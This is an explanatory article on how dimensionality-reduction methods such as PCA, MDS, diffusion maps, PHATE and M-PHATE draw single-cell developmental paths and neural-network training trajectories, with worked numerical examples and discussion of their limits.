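# Single-cell manifold embeddings and related methods for neural network training trajectories

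## What is a point, and what is a distance, when a training run is drawn as a path?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps that lower its error on a set of examples. To study this process, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. The ordered checkpoints from one run form a training trajectory, a path through a space with one dimension for every number that describes a checkpoint. This space has at least thousands of dimensions and often millions, so nobody can look at the path directly. Instead, people look at an embedding, a placement of the points in two or three dimensions that is meant to preserve chosen distances or neighbourhoods. Biologists draw similar embeddings of developing cells, and one of the methods for networks comes from them. Others come from physics and protein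 simulation.

Any such method requires a definition of a point and a way to measure the distance between two points. These choices determine much of what the picture can show, whatever software draws it.

### Cells and checkpoints

Single-cell transcriptomics measures which genes are active in individual cells by counting their RNA molecules, producing a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Biologists collect cells at a few times, an hour or a day apart, and try to reconstruct a continuous course of development from the rows. This is easier because cells do not develop in step, so even one sample can contain both early and late states. How a sample comes to contain this mix is a hard modelling question, according to *Studying stochastic systems biology of the cell with single-cell genomics data*.

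The usual product is a "pseudotime", an ordering of the cells by how far along they appear to be. For example, *Assessing the influence of distinct culture media on human pre-implantation development* takes data on 1,529 cells from human embryos and embeds them in three dimensions with PHATE, a method from single-cell biology that compares cells through random walks between similar ones. It then fits lines of descent through the embedded points and reads off each cell's pseudotime.

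That ordering is an inference, because most genome-wide methods destroy the cell they measure, so no cell appears in the table twice. *Live-seq enables temporal transcriptomic recording of single cells* presents an exception, and describes computed trajectories as statistical expectations rather than the routes that cells really took. Fitted paths can also run backwards in time. *Multiplexed single-cell imaging reveals diverging subpopulations with distinct senescence phenotypes* fitted paths through samples of 1,200 cells per time point and cut them off where this began to happen.

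Training runs don't have this difficulty, because saving a network doesn't alter it. A researcher can save the same network as often as they like, and anyone who keeps the files can later run new inputs through an old checkpoint. The checkpoints also come with a known order in time, which is what cell biologists work hardest to obtain, so a picture that lines them up from early to late shows little new. The interest has to lie in the shape of the path, or in whether two runs take the same one.

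### What can serve as a point

Researchers have built points from a checkpoint's weights, its hidden-unit activations, and its predictions. The weights are the contents of the checkpoint file, while the activations and predictions are computed from a given input. An activation is the number that a hidden unit, or internal node, outputs. In a network that classifies images, the predictions are probabilities, one for each possible label.

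| One point | Its coordinates | What one can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | RNA counts, gene by gene | Other cells measured for the same genes |
| One hidden unit at one epoch | Its activations on fixed inputs | Units in any layer, and the same unit at other epochs |
| One checkpoint, by weights | Every weight in the network | Checkpoints of the same architecture |
| One checkpoint, by outputs | Its predictions on fixed inputs | Any network that takes those inputs and gives the same kind of output |

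In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019), each point is one hidden unit at one epoch, or pass through the training data. A network with three layers of 64 units, recorded over 300 epochs, therefore gives 57,600 points. Hidden units take the place of cells, and inputs take the place of genes. Gigante and colleagues considered describing each unit by its weights but decided against it, because units in different layers have different numbers of incoming weights and some weights carry nothing relevant to the data, such as those attached to an always blank corner of an image. Describing units by their activations on a common set of inputs avoids both problems and makes a unit in the first layer comparable with one in the third. A unit can still be tracked through time only within one run, since nothing matches unit 17 of one network to unit 17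 of another.

The most literal choice is to use the weights themselves as coordinates, because training moves the network through that space. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 2.65 million weights, so each checkpoint is a point with 2.65 million coordinates. The natural distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. This distance is undefined between architectures with different numbers of weights, such as the image classifiers compared in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023), which have between 0.3 million and 43.9 million weights. Even within one architecture, the distance can mislead. Swapping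 two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the point without changing the function the network computes.

Using a network's outputs as its coordinates removes both obstacles. Mao and colleagues fixed the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave to every class for each image. The ten probabilities for an image sum to 1, so only nine are free, and each checkpoint has 450,000 coordinates. Any network that classifies these images is a point in this "prediction space", whatever its architecture. They placed 151,407 checkpoints in it, about 70 from each run, to test whether the runs follow a shared path. They measured the separation between checkpoints by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is minus the logarithm of the overlap between two probability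 distributions, averaged over the images.

Distance between networks' outputs depends on which inputs are chosen. Two networks that agree on those inputs are drawn at the same point, even if they reach their answers by different internal means or would disagree on every other input. Carroll and colleagues trained each of their models on a different collection of regression tasks, so they tested all of them on 512 sequences from the one task that every collection contained. With 16 predictions per sequence, each checkpoint became a row of 8,192 numbers.

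### PCA and multidimensional scaling

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the data so that the first axis lies along the direction of greatest variation, the second along the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. One keeps the first few axes and drops the rest.

Suppose a network produces one number for each of two inputs, and four successive checkpoints give (1, 1), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (7, 7). The average is (4, 4). Subtracting it leaves (−3, −3), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 3), whose squared distances from the centre are 18, 2, 2 and 18, a total of 40. The checkpoints vary most along the diagonal on which both outputs rise together, so this is the first axis. Their positions along it are −4.24, 0, 0 and 4.24, whose squares add up to 36. Their positions along the other diagonal are 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0, whose squares add up to 4. The "variance explained"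 by the first axis is its share of the total, 36 out of 40, or 90%. The axes are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each axis's share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

A one-dimensional picture of this run would keep 90% of the variance but put the second and third checkpoints, which are 2.83 apart, on the same spot, because it would leave out the sideways movement between them.

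The share of variance that the first few axes capture differs widely between studies. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) analysed a simulated enzyme through 387 coordinates of its backbone and found 90% of the motion in the first 20 axes. The two-dimensional picture in Carroll and colleagues' study captures 27.5% of the variance among their checkpoints. The number of states also limits the number of axes, whatever the system. Two points always fit on a line and three on a plane, and S states can vary along at most S − 1 axes, as Amadei and colleagues note for their protein. Seventy checkpoints from one run therefore need at most 69 axes, even in a space of 450,000 dimensions. A small number of axes is impressive only if it is small compared with this limit and with the number that a path without structure would need.

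Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from distances alone. For the same four checkpoints, the squared distance is 72 between the first and the fourth, 8 between the second and the third, and 20 for each of the other four pairs. Arrange these in a square table with zeros on the diagonal. The classical version of MDS then centres the table by replacing each squared distance with

$$b_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ij}^2 - \text{row mean} - \text{column mean} + \text{overall mean}\right).$$

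The row means are 28, 12, 12 and 28, the column means are the same, and the overall mean is 20. The entry for the first and fourth checkpoints becomes −½(72 − 28 − 28 + 20) = −18, and the whole table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 & 0 & -18 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -18 & 0 & 0 & 18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 36, 4, 0 and 0. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives −4.24, 0, 0, 4.24 on the first axis and 0, −1.41, 1.41, 0 on the second (the signs are arbitrary). This reproduces the PCA picture without the outputs.

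The two methods agree because the distances were Euclidean. But MDS works with any table of distances, and *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) presents intensive PCA, the method that Mao and colleagues used, as an extension that applies the same centring to distances between probability distributions. Some eigenvalues can then be negative, in which case no ordinary Euclidean map can reproduce the distances exactly.

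PCA is also limited to projecting onto flat directions. If the points lie on a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions inside the larger space, distant parts of the surface may overlap in the projection. Isomap addresses this by measuring distances along the shortest route through a network of near neighbours and passing them to MDS. The t-SNE method converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours and arranges the points in the plane to preserve those probabilities. UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and arranges the points to keep linked ones close.

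Researchers disagree about how well t-SNE and UMAP preserve the large-scale structure of the data. Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, credit UMAP with better preserving the data's topology, while Mao and colleagues hold that both methods distort the global geometry. *Cell cycle controls long-range calcium signaling in the regenerating epidermis* uses PHATE on the grounds that UMAP and t-SNE tend to break trajectories into pieces, which would be a serious fault when drawing a path.

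### Where the methods come from

Only one of the methods for networks, M-PHATE, descends from single-cell biology. Gigante and colleagues developed it by applying PHATE to hidden units linked within and across epochs. Gigante and Krishnaswamy had both worked on PHATE. PHATE in turn builds on a method from outside biology, diffusion maps, which Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon published in 2006 in a journal of applied harmonic analysis.

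Intensive PCA comes from physics. Quinn and colleagues at Cornell developed it to see the whole range of predictions that a probabilistic model can make, and derived its distance using a technique from the theory of disordered magnets. They tried it on the Ising model of magnetism, the cosmic microwave background and a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In the digit example, each point was one of 10,000 test images, and the points separated into ten clusters as training went on. Mao and colleagues, whose team included James Sethna from the Cornell group, instead represented the entire network as a point.

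Essential dynamics is PCA applied to the successive states of a moving system, as Hayward (2023) confirms in a review of its use on proteins. Amadei and colleagues introduced it in 1993 for the enzyme lysozyme, hoping that the leading axes would capture the motions that matter for the protein's function and the rest would contain only local jitter. Carroll and colleagues trace their analysis to that work, and took from neuroscience the version that handles several trajectories at once. The 1993 theory assumes a protein in equilibrium, fluctuating around an average shape, whereas a network in training leaves its random starting point and does not come back. The original reason for trusting the leading axes therefore does not automatically apply to networks.

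The term "developmental interpretability" also draws on biology, but only by analogy. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed it for the study of how structure emerges in a network during training through phase transitions, or sudden qualitative changes. They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which usually analyses a finished network, and compared it to understanding an organism by studying the key steps of its embryonic development. Their programme is based on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. In this theory, learning can jump between qualitatively different solutions.

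The meaning of "developmental interpretability" has since broadened. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applies the term to any study of how a model's mechanisms form and change during training. A later note from the original group, *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, reserves it for work that takes its predictions and measuring tools from singular learning theory. All the embeddings of checkpoints described here fit the broader definition, but essential dynamics alone does not fit the narrower one, because PCA does not depend on a theory of learning. Carroll and colleagues pair it with the local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from singular learning theory that estimates a network's effective complexity from how fast the loss (its measured error) rises around the current weights. Hoogland, Wang and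 colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divide training into stages using only the LLC, with one number per checkpoint and no embedding.

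## How do diffusion maps and PHATE draw a developmental path from a cloud of cells?

Small distances in single-cell data are informative because two cells with nearly the same RNA counts are probably at nearly the same point of development. Large distances are less informative because a developing cell's path through the data bends as genes switch on and off, and the straight line between an early cell and a late one can pass through combinations of gene activity that no cell has. Diffusion maps and PHATE both rely on the small distances and use a random walk from neighbour to neighbour to work out the large ones.

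*Geometric diffusions as a tool for harmonic analysis* (Coifman, Lafon and colleagues, 2005) set out the framework, and *Diffusion maps* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006) developed the theory at length.

### Diffusion maps step by step

The method begins with an affinity kernel, a table of similarities between all pairs of cells. The usual choice is the Gaussian,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

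where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between two cells and ε sets the scale. Two identical cells have an affinity of 1. Two cells √ε apart have an affinity of 0.37, and at three times that distance it has dropped to 0.0001, so distant pairs hardly count.

Dividing each row of the table by its sum gives the diffusion operator P. The entry in row x and column y is the probability that a walker at cell x moves to cell y in one step. The t-th power of P gives the probabilities after t steps, written p_t(x, y). Coifman and Lafon illustrate this with 900 points in three clusters. After 8 steps, the table of probabilities still shows three separate blocks. After 64 steps, the two closest clusters have merged, and after 1,024, the probabilities no longer depend on where the walker started. The number of steps therefore sets the scale, and increasing it removes fine detail until only the coarsest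 divisions remain.

Two cells are close in this geometry if walkers starting from them tend to end up in the same places. The diffusion distance makes this exact:

$$D_t(x,y)^2 = \sum_u \frac{\left(p_t(x,u)-p_t(y,u)\right)^2}{\pi(u)},$$

where π(u) is the share of time that a walker spends at cell u in the long run. This distance takes in every route of length t between the two cells. That makes it more resistant to noise than the length of the single shortest route, which one stray cell can cut in half by bridging a gap.

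The diffusion map takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector assigns each cell a number such that averaging the numbers over a walker's possible next steps from any cell gives that cell's own number multiplied by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. One eigenvector has eigenvalue 1 and gives every cell the same number, so it doesn't distinguish between cells. The others, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, have smaller eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, .... The map places cell x at the coordinates (λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x), ...). If all the coordinates are kept, Euclidean distance in the map equals the diffusion distance. A few are often enough, because raising small eigenvalues to the power t makes them negligible.

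### Three cells in a row

Take a chain of three cells, each with an affinity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to a neighbour and 0 to a cell two places away. The row sums are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0.5&1&0.5\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/4&1/2&1/4\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

A walker can't go from the first cell to the third in one step, but it can get there in two steps through the middle cell, with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. This is how the method relates cells that have no direct affinity.

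The eigenvalues are 1, 2/3 and 1/6, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (2, −3, 2). The first eigenvector is uninformative because it gives every cell the same value, so the map uses the other two as coordinates. After one step, (2, −3, 2) has a quarter of the weight of (1, 0, −1), and each further step divides that ratio by four. After four steps the weights are 0.0008 and 0.198, so almost all the weight is on (1, 0, −1), which places the cells in their order along the chain.

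The calculation used no information about time, and the eigenvector (−1, 0, 1) would work equally well, so the map doesn't show which end of the chain is the beginning. A biologist has to choose the starting point using outside knowledge, for instance by identifying a known stem cell.

### Crowded and sparse stretches

Real samples contain far more cells from some stages than from others, because some cell types divide faster or are easier to collect. More routes connect cells in a crowded region, so a diffusion map that isn't corrected for density places them closer together than their measurements warrant.

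Coifman and Lafon correct for this by dividing each affinity by the local density at both points before scaling the rows. They test the correction on closed curves of different shapes with unevenly spaced points. Without it, the map tends to produce corners where the points crowd together. The corrected map turns each curve into a perfect circle, removing its bends but preserving the spacing of points along it. A diffusion map shows how points connect and how far apart they lie along the surface, so a turn in the picture need not correspond to a turn in gene space.

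Haghverdi, Buettner and Theis adapted the method to cells in *Diffusion maps for high-dimensional single-cell analysis of differentiation data* (2015). They used the density correction and set each cell's affinity to itself to zero, because that value carries information about local density. To choose the kernel's width, they measured how quickly cells gain neighbours as the width grows. The number of neighbours grows in proportion to the width if the cells lie along a line, to its square if they lie on a sheet, and so on, so the growth rate gives an estimate of dimension at each width. They chose a width where this estimate peaks and starts to fall, which is a sign that lower-dimensional structure is emerging from the noise.

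The first test used a simulated system of three pairs of mutually inhibiting genes, in which cells make two successive choices and end up as one of four types. With 600 evenly sampled cells and no added noise, PCA separated the four branches about as well as the diffusion map did. With 1,800 cells, heavy added noise and one over-sampled branch, the diffusion map still drew four branches of equal size, while PCA and t-SNE gave noisier pictures in which the two rarer branches looked smaller.

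The results on real cells were more mixed. For 429 cells from early mouse embryos, the diffusion map showed two successive branchings that earlier studies had also found but that were unclear in PCA and t-SNE. For 90 cells from human embryos, it did only slightly better than PCA and t-SNE. For 597 mouse blood stem cells and their descendants, the branching agreed with the accepted family tree, but the eigenvalues had no clear gap between structure and noise. Haghverdi and colleagues relied on known biology to support the map's plausibility, which would not be possible in a system whose family tree is unknown.

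They also point out that if cells switch abruptly from one state to another, the sample may contain none in between, and the map then shows two disconnected groups. Checkpoints saved too far apart can leave the same kind of gap.

### Why two dimensions are often too few

One coordinate is enough to order the cells in a chain, but a branching structure needs more. Suppose a central cell has four neighbours, each with an affinity of 0.5 to the centre and 0 to the other three, and every cell has an affinity of 1 to itself. The random walk on this star has eigenvalues 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. The three coordinates with eigenvalue 2/3 matter equally, and a longer walk doesn't reduce the number needed because all three shrink at the same rate. The four outer cells are equidistant from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so no flat drawing can preserve their distances.

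The same thing happened when Haghverdi and colleagues simulated a tree with four end states. The eigenvalues indicated four leading dimensions, so the team had to show the tree in several three-dimensional views. A plot of the first two diffusion coordinates may lay one branch on top of another because the coordinate that separates them is the third or fourth.

Even an unbranched path takes up more than one coordinate at short diffusion times, because later eigenvectors oscillate more and more along the same path. In the three-cell chain, the vector (2, −3, 2) is high at both ends and low in the middle, although the cells lie in a row. On a long, evenly sampled path, the first coordinate follows a cosine, which is flat at the ends. This bunches together the cells near each end, so the first tenth of the path spans less than a sixth of the distance that the middle tenth does.

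### What PHATE changes

PHATE (Potential of Heat-diffusion for Affinity-based Transition Embedding) is a response to these difficulties. In *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019), including Coifman, kept the random walk but replaced the steps before and after it.

**The kernel.** A single width for all cells is too narrow for sparse regions or too wide for dense ones. PHATE gives each cell its own width, ε_k(x), equal to the distance from that cell to its k-th nearest neighbour. The affinity is then

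$$K(x,y)=\tfrac12\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{\varepsilon_k(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]+\tfrac12\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert}{\varepsilon_k(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

Averaging the two terms keeps the kernel symmetric. Suppose a cell in a sparse region has a width of 4, a cell in a dense region has a width of 1, and they are 2 apart. The first term is then almost 0.5 and the second almost 0, so the isolated cell stays connected because of its larger width.

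The exponent α controls how sharply affinity falls with distance. With α = 2 the terms are Gaussian, and a wide Gaussian has a long tail, so an isolated cell would have some affinity to cells far outside its neighbourhood. A larger α cuts off the tail. At half the width, affinity is 0.78 for α = 2 and 0.999 for α = 10. At one and a half times the width, it is 0.11 for α = 2 and practically zero for α = 10. Moon and colleagues found that k of about 5 and α of about 10 worked for all their data, while the PHATE software documentation lists defaults of k = 5 and α = 40.

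**The number of steps.** After scaling the rows to obtain P, PHATE needs a value for t. Too few steps leave the noise in, and too many merge branches that are really separate. To find a compromise, PHATE raises the eigenvalues of P to the power t, divides them by their sum to get shares η₁, η₂ and so on, and computes the von Neumann entropy

$$H(t)=-\sum_i \eta_i(t)\log \eta_i(t).$$

The entropy is high when many eigenvalues matter and zero when only one does. For the three-cell chain, it is 0.92 after one step, 0.45 after four and 0.16 after eight. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of dimensions, which falls from 2.5 to 1.6 and then 1.2. This count includes the uninformative dimension.

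In noisy data with many cells, H(t) first drops steeply as the many small eigenvalues vanish, then declines slowly as the large ones shrink. The software sets t at the knee, the bend between these two phases, which it finds by fitting a straight line to each side and minimising the error. This assumes that noise corresponds to the small eigenvalues. A rare cell type may also contribute only small eigenvalues, and it can't be distinguished from noise by the entropy.

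**The logarithm.** The diffusion distance compares probabilities by subtraction. PHATE takes their logarithms first, and calls the result the potential distance:

$$V_t(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_u\left(\log p_t(x,u)-\log p_t(y,u)\right)^2}.$$

Subtracting logarithms compares ratios. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 now counts as much as a change from 0.1 to 0.2, as Moon and colleagues put it. The three-cell chain shows what this does. After two steps, walkers that started at the first cell and at the middle cell have the following probabilities of being at each place:

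| Where the walker is | Started at first cell | Started at middle cell | Difference | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.528 | 0.292 | 0.236 | 0.59 |
| Middle cell | 0.389 | 0.417 | −0.028 | −0.07 |
| Third cell | 0.083 | 0.292 | −0.208 | −1.25 |

The first cell has no direct affinity to the third. The third cell contributes 44% of the squared diffusion distance between the first two cells and 81% of their squared potential distance. The logarithm makes each cell's position depend more on its relation to distant parts of the data.

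The effect is larger on a long path. Away from the ends, a walker's probabilities after a moderate number of steps form a bell curve around the starting cell. Once two such curves no longer overlap, moving the starting cells further apart hardly changes the diffusion distance. Potential distance compares the logarithms of these curves, which are parabolas. The difference between two shifted copies of a parabola is a straight line whose slope is proportional to the shift, so the potential distance keeps growing as the cells move apart. Moon and colleagues show that on a half circle, diffusion distances squeeze the points together at the two ends, while potential distances do not. On a full circle, which has no ends, the two methods give the same picture.

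The logarithm of zero is undefined, so in the three-cell chain the potential distance is defined only from the second step, when every cell has become reachable. Ratios between very small probabilities can also be large even when those probabilities reflect a few chance links between cells. PHATE depends on the random walk to smooth such links away before it takes logarithms, so the choice of t matters more than in a method that ignores very small probabilities.

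**The drawing.** A diffusion map would now keep the leading eigenvectors. PHATE instead passes the table of potential distances to metric MDS. Classical MDS supplies a starting arrangement, and the points then move so as to minimise

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\left(V_t(x_i,x_j)-\lVert \hat x_i-\hat x_j\rVert\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}V_t(x_i,x_j)^2},$$

where x̂ᵢ is the position of cell i on the page. This quantity is a measure of stress, and it would be zero if the drawing reproduced every potential distance.

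Dropping the third eigenvector removes whatever it described, whereas metric MDS spreads the error over the whole drawing. In the star with four arms, metric MDS gives all four outer cells separate positions, but the distances between them can't all be equal on a flat page. If the cells end up at the corners of a square, opposite ones are 41% further apart than adjacent ones, and a reader might wrongly conclude that they are less closely related. Moon and colleagues accept this kind of error because they think exact distances between different branches matter little as long as readers can tell the branches apart.

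### How well does it work?

The main numerical test of PHATE used simulated cells, for which the true structure is known. Moon and colleagues generated 50 datasets with branches and 50 with clusters, and corrupted them in four ways: deleting counts, adding variation, removing cells and removing genes. They then ran PHATE and 11 other methods on the corrupted data at default settings. Their score, DEMaP, is the rank correlation between distances in the two-dimensional picture and distances along the manifold in the uncorrupted data. PHATE scored highest in 22 of 24 comparisons, and UMAP came second overall.

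These results are evidence that PHATE handles noise well, but its developers also designed the score. The score is higher when a picture reproduces distances along the manifold, which PHATE is designed to do and t-SNE isn't. On average, PHATE also did as well as or better than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA at keeping simulated clusters intact. This is stronger evidence because the test used an existing measure, the adjusted Rand index.

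PHATE recovered the branches of an artificial tree in 60 dimensions, which PCA blurred and t-SNE broke into pieces. A separate procedure then marked the branch points by looking for places where the data locally have more dimensions, as they do where several lines meet, and assigned the tree's points to branches without error. Moon and colleagues warn that in real data the suggested branch points may not correspond to real decisions by cells.

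It is harder to judge from these tests how well PHATE handles uneven sampling. Haghverdi and colleagues varied the density of one branch relative to another when they tested diffusion maps, but neither PHATE test did. The artificial tree had evenly sampled branches, and the subsampling test removed cells at random, which thins every branch alike. In the subsampling test, scores on the branching datasets were the same with 50% of the cells as with 95%, and PHATE still beat the other methods on both kinds of data with only 5%. The adaptive kernel should help when branches differ in density, because it keeps sparse branches connected, but it does not remove the influence of density as the explicit correction does.

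PHATE's output also changes little across a range of settings. On a dataset of cells reprogrammed into stem cells, the plots for t between 50 and 200 were nearly identical. Scores on the simulated data hardly varied with k, t or α as long as α was 10 or less, which is below the software's current default.

### The embryoid bodies

To test PHATE on new biological data, Moon and colleagues grew human embryonic stem cells as embryoid bodies, which are floating clumps of cells that go through some of the changes of an early embryo. They took samples every three days for 27 days and measured about 31,000 cells. In their figures, the samples fall into five groups of two collection days each, from days 0 and 3 to days 24 and 27. The embedding they analysed in detail contains 16,285 cells.

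The picture runs from early to late cells and fans out from day 18 onwards, even though PHATE was not given the collection days. Using 80 marker genes from earlier literature, the team labelled the regions of the picture and drew a family tree leading from stem cells to precursors of nerve, heart, gut and other tissues. The tree contains three intermediate states that they believed nobody had described. The first can produce both neural crest (an embryonic tissue that forms parts of the face and peripheral nerves, among other things) and other neural cells. The second leads to endoderm, the tissue that lines the gut, and the third leads to heart muscle.

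The team then checked two regions of the embedding in the laboratory, the neural crest branch and a branch of heart precursors. For each region, they looked for characteristic cell-surface proteins that had available antibodies. They chose CD49d for neural crest and a combination of CD82 and CD142 for the heart precursors. They used these proteins to pull matching cells out of a live culture with a sorting machine, then measured the average gene activity of each sorted batch and compared it with each cell in the embedding. Both batches best matched cells in the intended region.

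The experiment confirms that the two regions correspond to populations that can be physically separated, with gene activity like that of the cells in the picture. Part of the agreement was expected, because the surface proteins were chosen from the same data as the picture. The experiment also didn't follow any cell over time, so it couldn't show that the sorted cells had reached their state along the branch that PHATE drew, or that they would become what the family tree predicts. Those claims remain inferences, as in any pseudotime analysis.

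### Can two dimensions be trusted?

PHATE's final step reduces the data to two or three dimensions, and biologists disagree about what such pictures are good for. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that going from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They consider the pictures counter-productive for exploring data because they find the distortions extensive and the ways people use the pictures inconsistent. They recommend starting from a hypothesis and building an embedding suited to it.

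The four-armed star showed the difficulty on a small scale. *RNA velocity unraveled* (2022) argues that distortion in two-dimensional pictures grows in proportion to the number of cells, and that PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can all suggest relations between cells that the data don't contain.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. They concede that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve high-dimensional distances, but they find that the embeddings carry biological information when judged by whether cells keep their neighbours and whether cells of one type stay together. The title refers to a claim they attribute to Chari and Pachter, that such embeddings are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant.

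Both sides agree that the distances are wrong. The reply is convincing for the most common use of these pictures, seeing which types of cell are present, because that depends on neighbourhoods. It is less convincing for reading a developmental path. The order of cells along an unbranched stretch also depends mainly on neighbourhoods, but the length of a branch, the angle between two branches and the width of a gap depend on distances. Lause and colleagues were also defending t-SNE and UMAP, whereas PHATE is designed to preserve large distances better. This encourages readers to interpret the lengths, angles and gaps in PHATE pictures, which the argument doesn't cover.

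Moon and colleagues clustered the embryoid-body cells in a ten-dimensional PHATE embedding and used more than two dimensions to order cells along branches in other datasets. They reserved the two-dimensional plot for display. Anyone who finds a branch in a two-dimensional PHATE plot can check whether it is still there in ten dimensions.

More recent work locates distortion in a given plot rather than arguing about distortion in general. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) does this for t-SNE and UMAP, and uses the result to choose their settings. Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, released software that displays distortion interactively, citing evidence that embeddings can suggest clusters absent from the original data. UMAP gets this attention because it is widely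 used. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* (2026) describes PCA followed by a neighbour graph and UMAP as the de facto standard.

For PHATE, the stress left after metric MDS is a partial check on the drawing. It measures how far the drawing departs from the potential distances, which already depend on the kernel, the number of steps and the logarithm. The stress could therefore be almost zero even if the random walk had smoothed two real branches into one.

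## How does M-PHATE follow hidden units through training?

Hidden units, unlike cells, can be individually identified at every epoch. M-PHATE (multislice PHATE, where each slice is an epoch) uses this information to build an affinity kernel that links each hidden unit to itself at other epochs and to other units at the same epoch. It then applies PHATE to this kernel.

### Preparing the activations

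The method starts from a three-way table, which Gigante and colleagues call the time trace, with one number for every combination of epoch, hidden unit and input. The inputs are a small sample that stays the same throughout. The examples on the software's page, *M-PHATE*, use 100 images of handwritten digits, ten of each digit. With that sample, recording 192 units over 300 epochs would give 5.76 million numbers. Gigante and colleagues mostly used images that the network had not trained on, but they got equivalent results when they repeated one experiment with training images.

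Raw activations are a poor basis for comparing units. Most of the variation among them comes from each unit's bias, a constant that shifts its output for every input. Their scale is also arbitrary, because the next layer can make up for a weak signal with a larger weight. M-PHATE therefore z-scores each unit at each epoch, which means subtracting the unit's mean over the inputs and dividing by its standard deviation:

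$$T(\tau,i,k)=\frac{F_i^{(\tau)}(Y_k)-\text{mean}_{\ell}\,F_i^{(\tau)}(Y_\ell)}{\text{s.d.}_{\ell}\,F_i^{(\tau)}(Y_\ell)}.$$

Here F is the activation of unit i on input Y_k after τ epochs, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all p inputs. Z-scoring removes the unit's average level and scale, leaving the pattern of which inputs excite it more or less than average. The squared distance between two z-scored units is 2p(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their responses. With 100 inputs, two units with perfectly correlated responses are at distance 0, two with uncorrelated responses are about 14.1 apart, and two with exactly opposite responses are 20 apart.

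With z-scoring, a unit doesn't move if all its responses become ten times stronger but keep the same pattern. If a unit barely responds to any input, z-scoring magnifies its small variations to the same scale as other units' variations. A unit with the same output for every input has no z-score, because its standard deviation is zero.

### The multislice kernel

For two units i and j at the same epoch τ, the affinity is

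$$K_{\text{intra}}^{(\tau)}(i,j)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\rVert}{\sigma_{(\tau,i)}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where σ is the distance from unit i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the units at that epoch. This is PHATE's adaptive kernel applied to one epoch at a time, and Gigante and colleagues set k = 2 and α = 5 throughout. If every distance between the units at one epoch doubled, σ would double too and the affinities would stay the same. The within-epoch affinities therefore carry no information about how different the units' responses are overall, only about which units are relatively close.

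For one unit i at two different epochs τ and υ, the affinity is a Gaussian,

$$K_{\text{inter}}^{(i)}(\tau,\upsilon)=\exp\left[-\frac{\lVert T(\tau,i)-T(\upsilon,i)\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}\right],$$

with the same width ε for every unit and epoch. To set ε, M-PHATE measures how far each unit at each epoch is from its 25th nearest neighbour among its own states at other epochs, and takes the average. The fixed width lets differences in pace show. A unit that is changing quickly has weak links to its recent past, while one that has settled has strong links to many of its epochs. An adaptive width would stretch to fit each case and hide the difference.

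All other entries of the kernel are zero, so a unit at one epoch has no direct affinity to a different unit at another epoch, even if their responses are identical. The idea of linking each node to itself across slices comes from network science. M-PHATE weights these links by similarity, whereas earlier work, as Gigante and colleagues note, gave them all the same weight.

Take two units, A and B, at two epochs, and order the points as A at epoch 1, B at epoch 1, A at epoch 2, B at epoch 2. The kernel is

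$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&a_1&c_A&0\\a_1&1&0&c_B\\c_A&0&1&a_2\\0&c_B&a_2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where a₁ and a₂ are the affinities between the two units at each epoch, and c_A and c_B are the affinities of each unit to itself across epochs. In a larger network, the affinity from A to B can differ from the affinity from B to A, because each uses its own width σ. M-PHATE removes the difference by averaging the matrix with its transpose.

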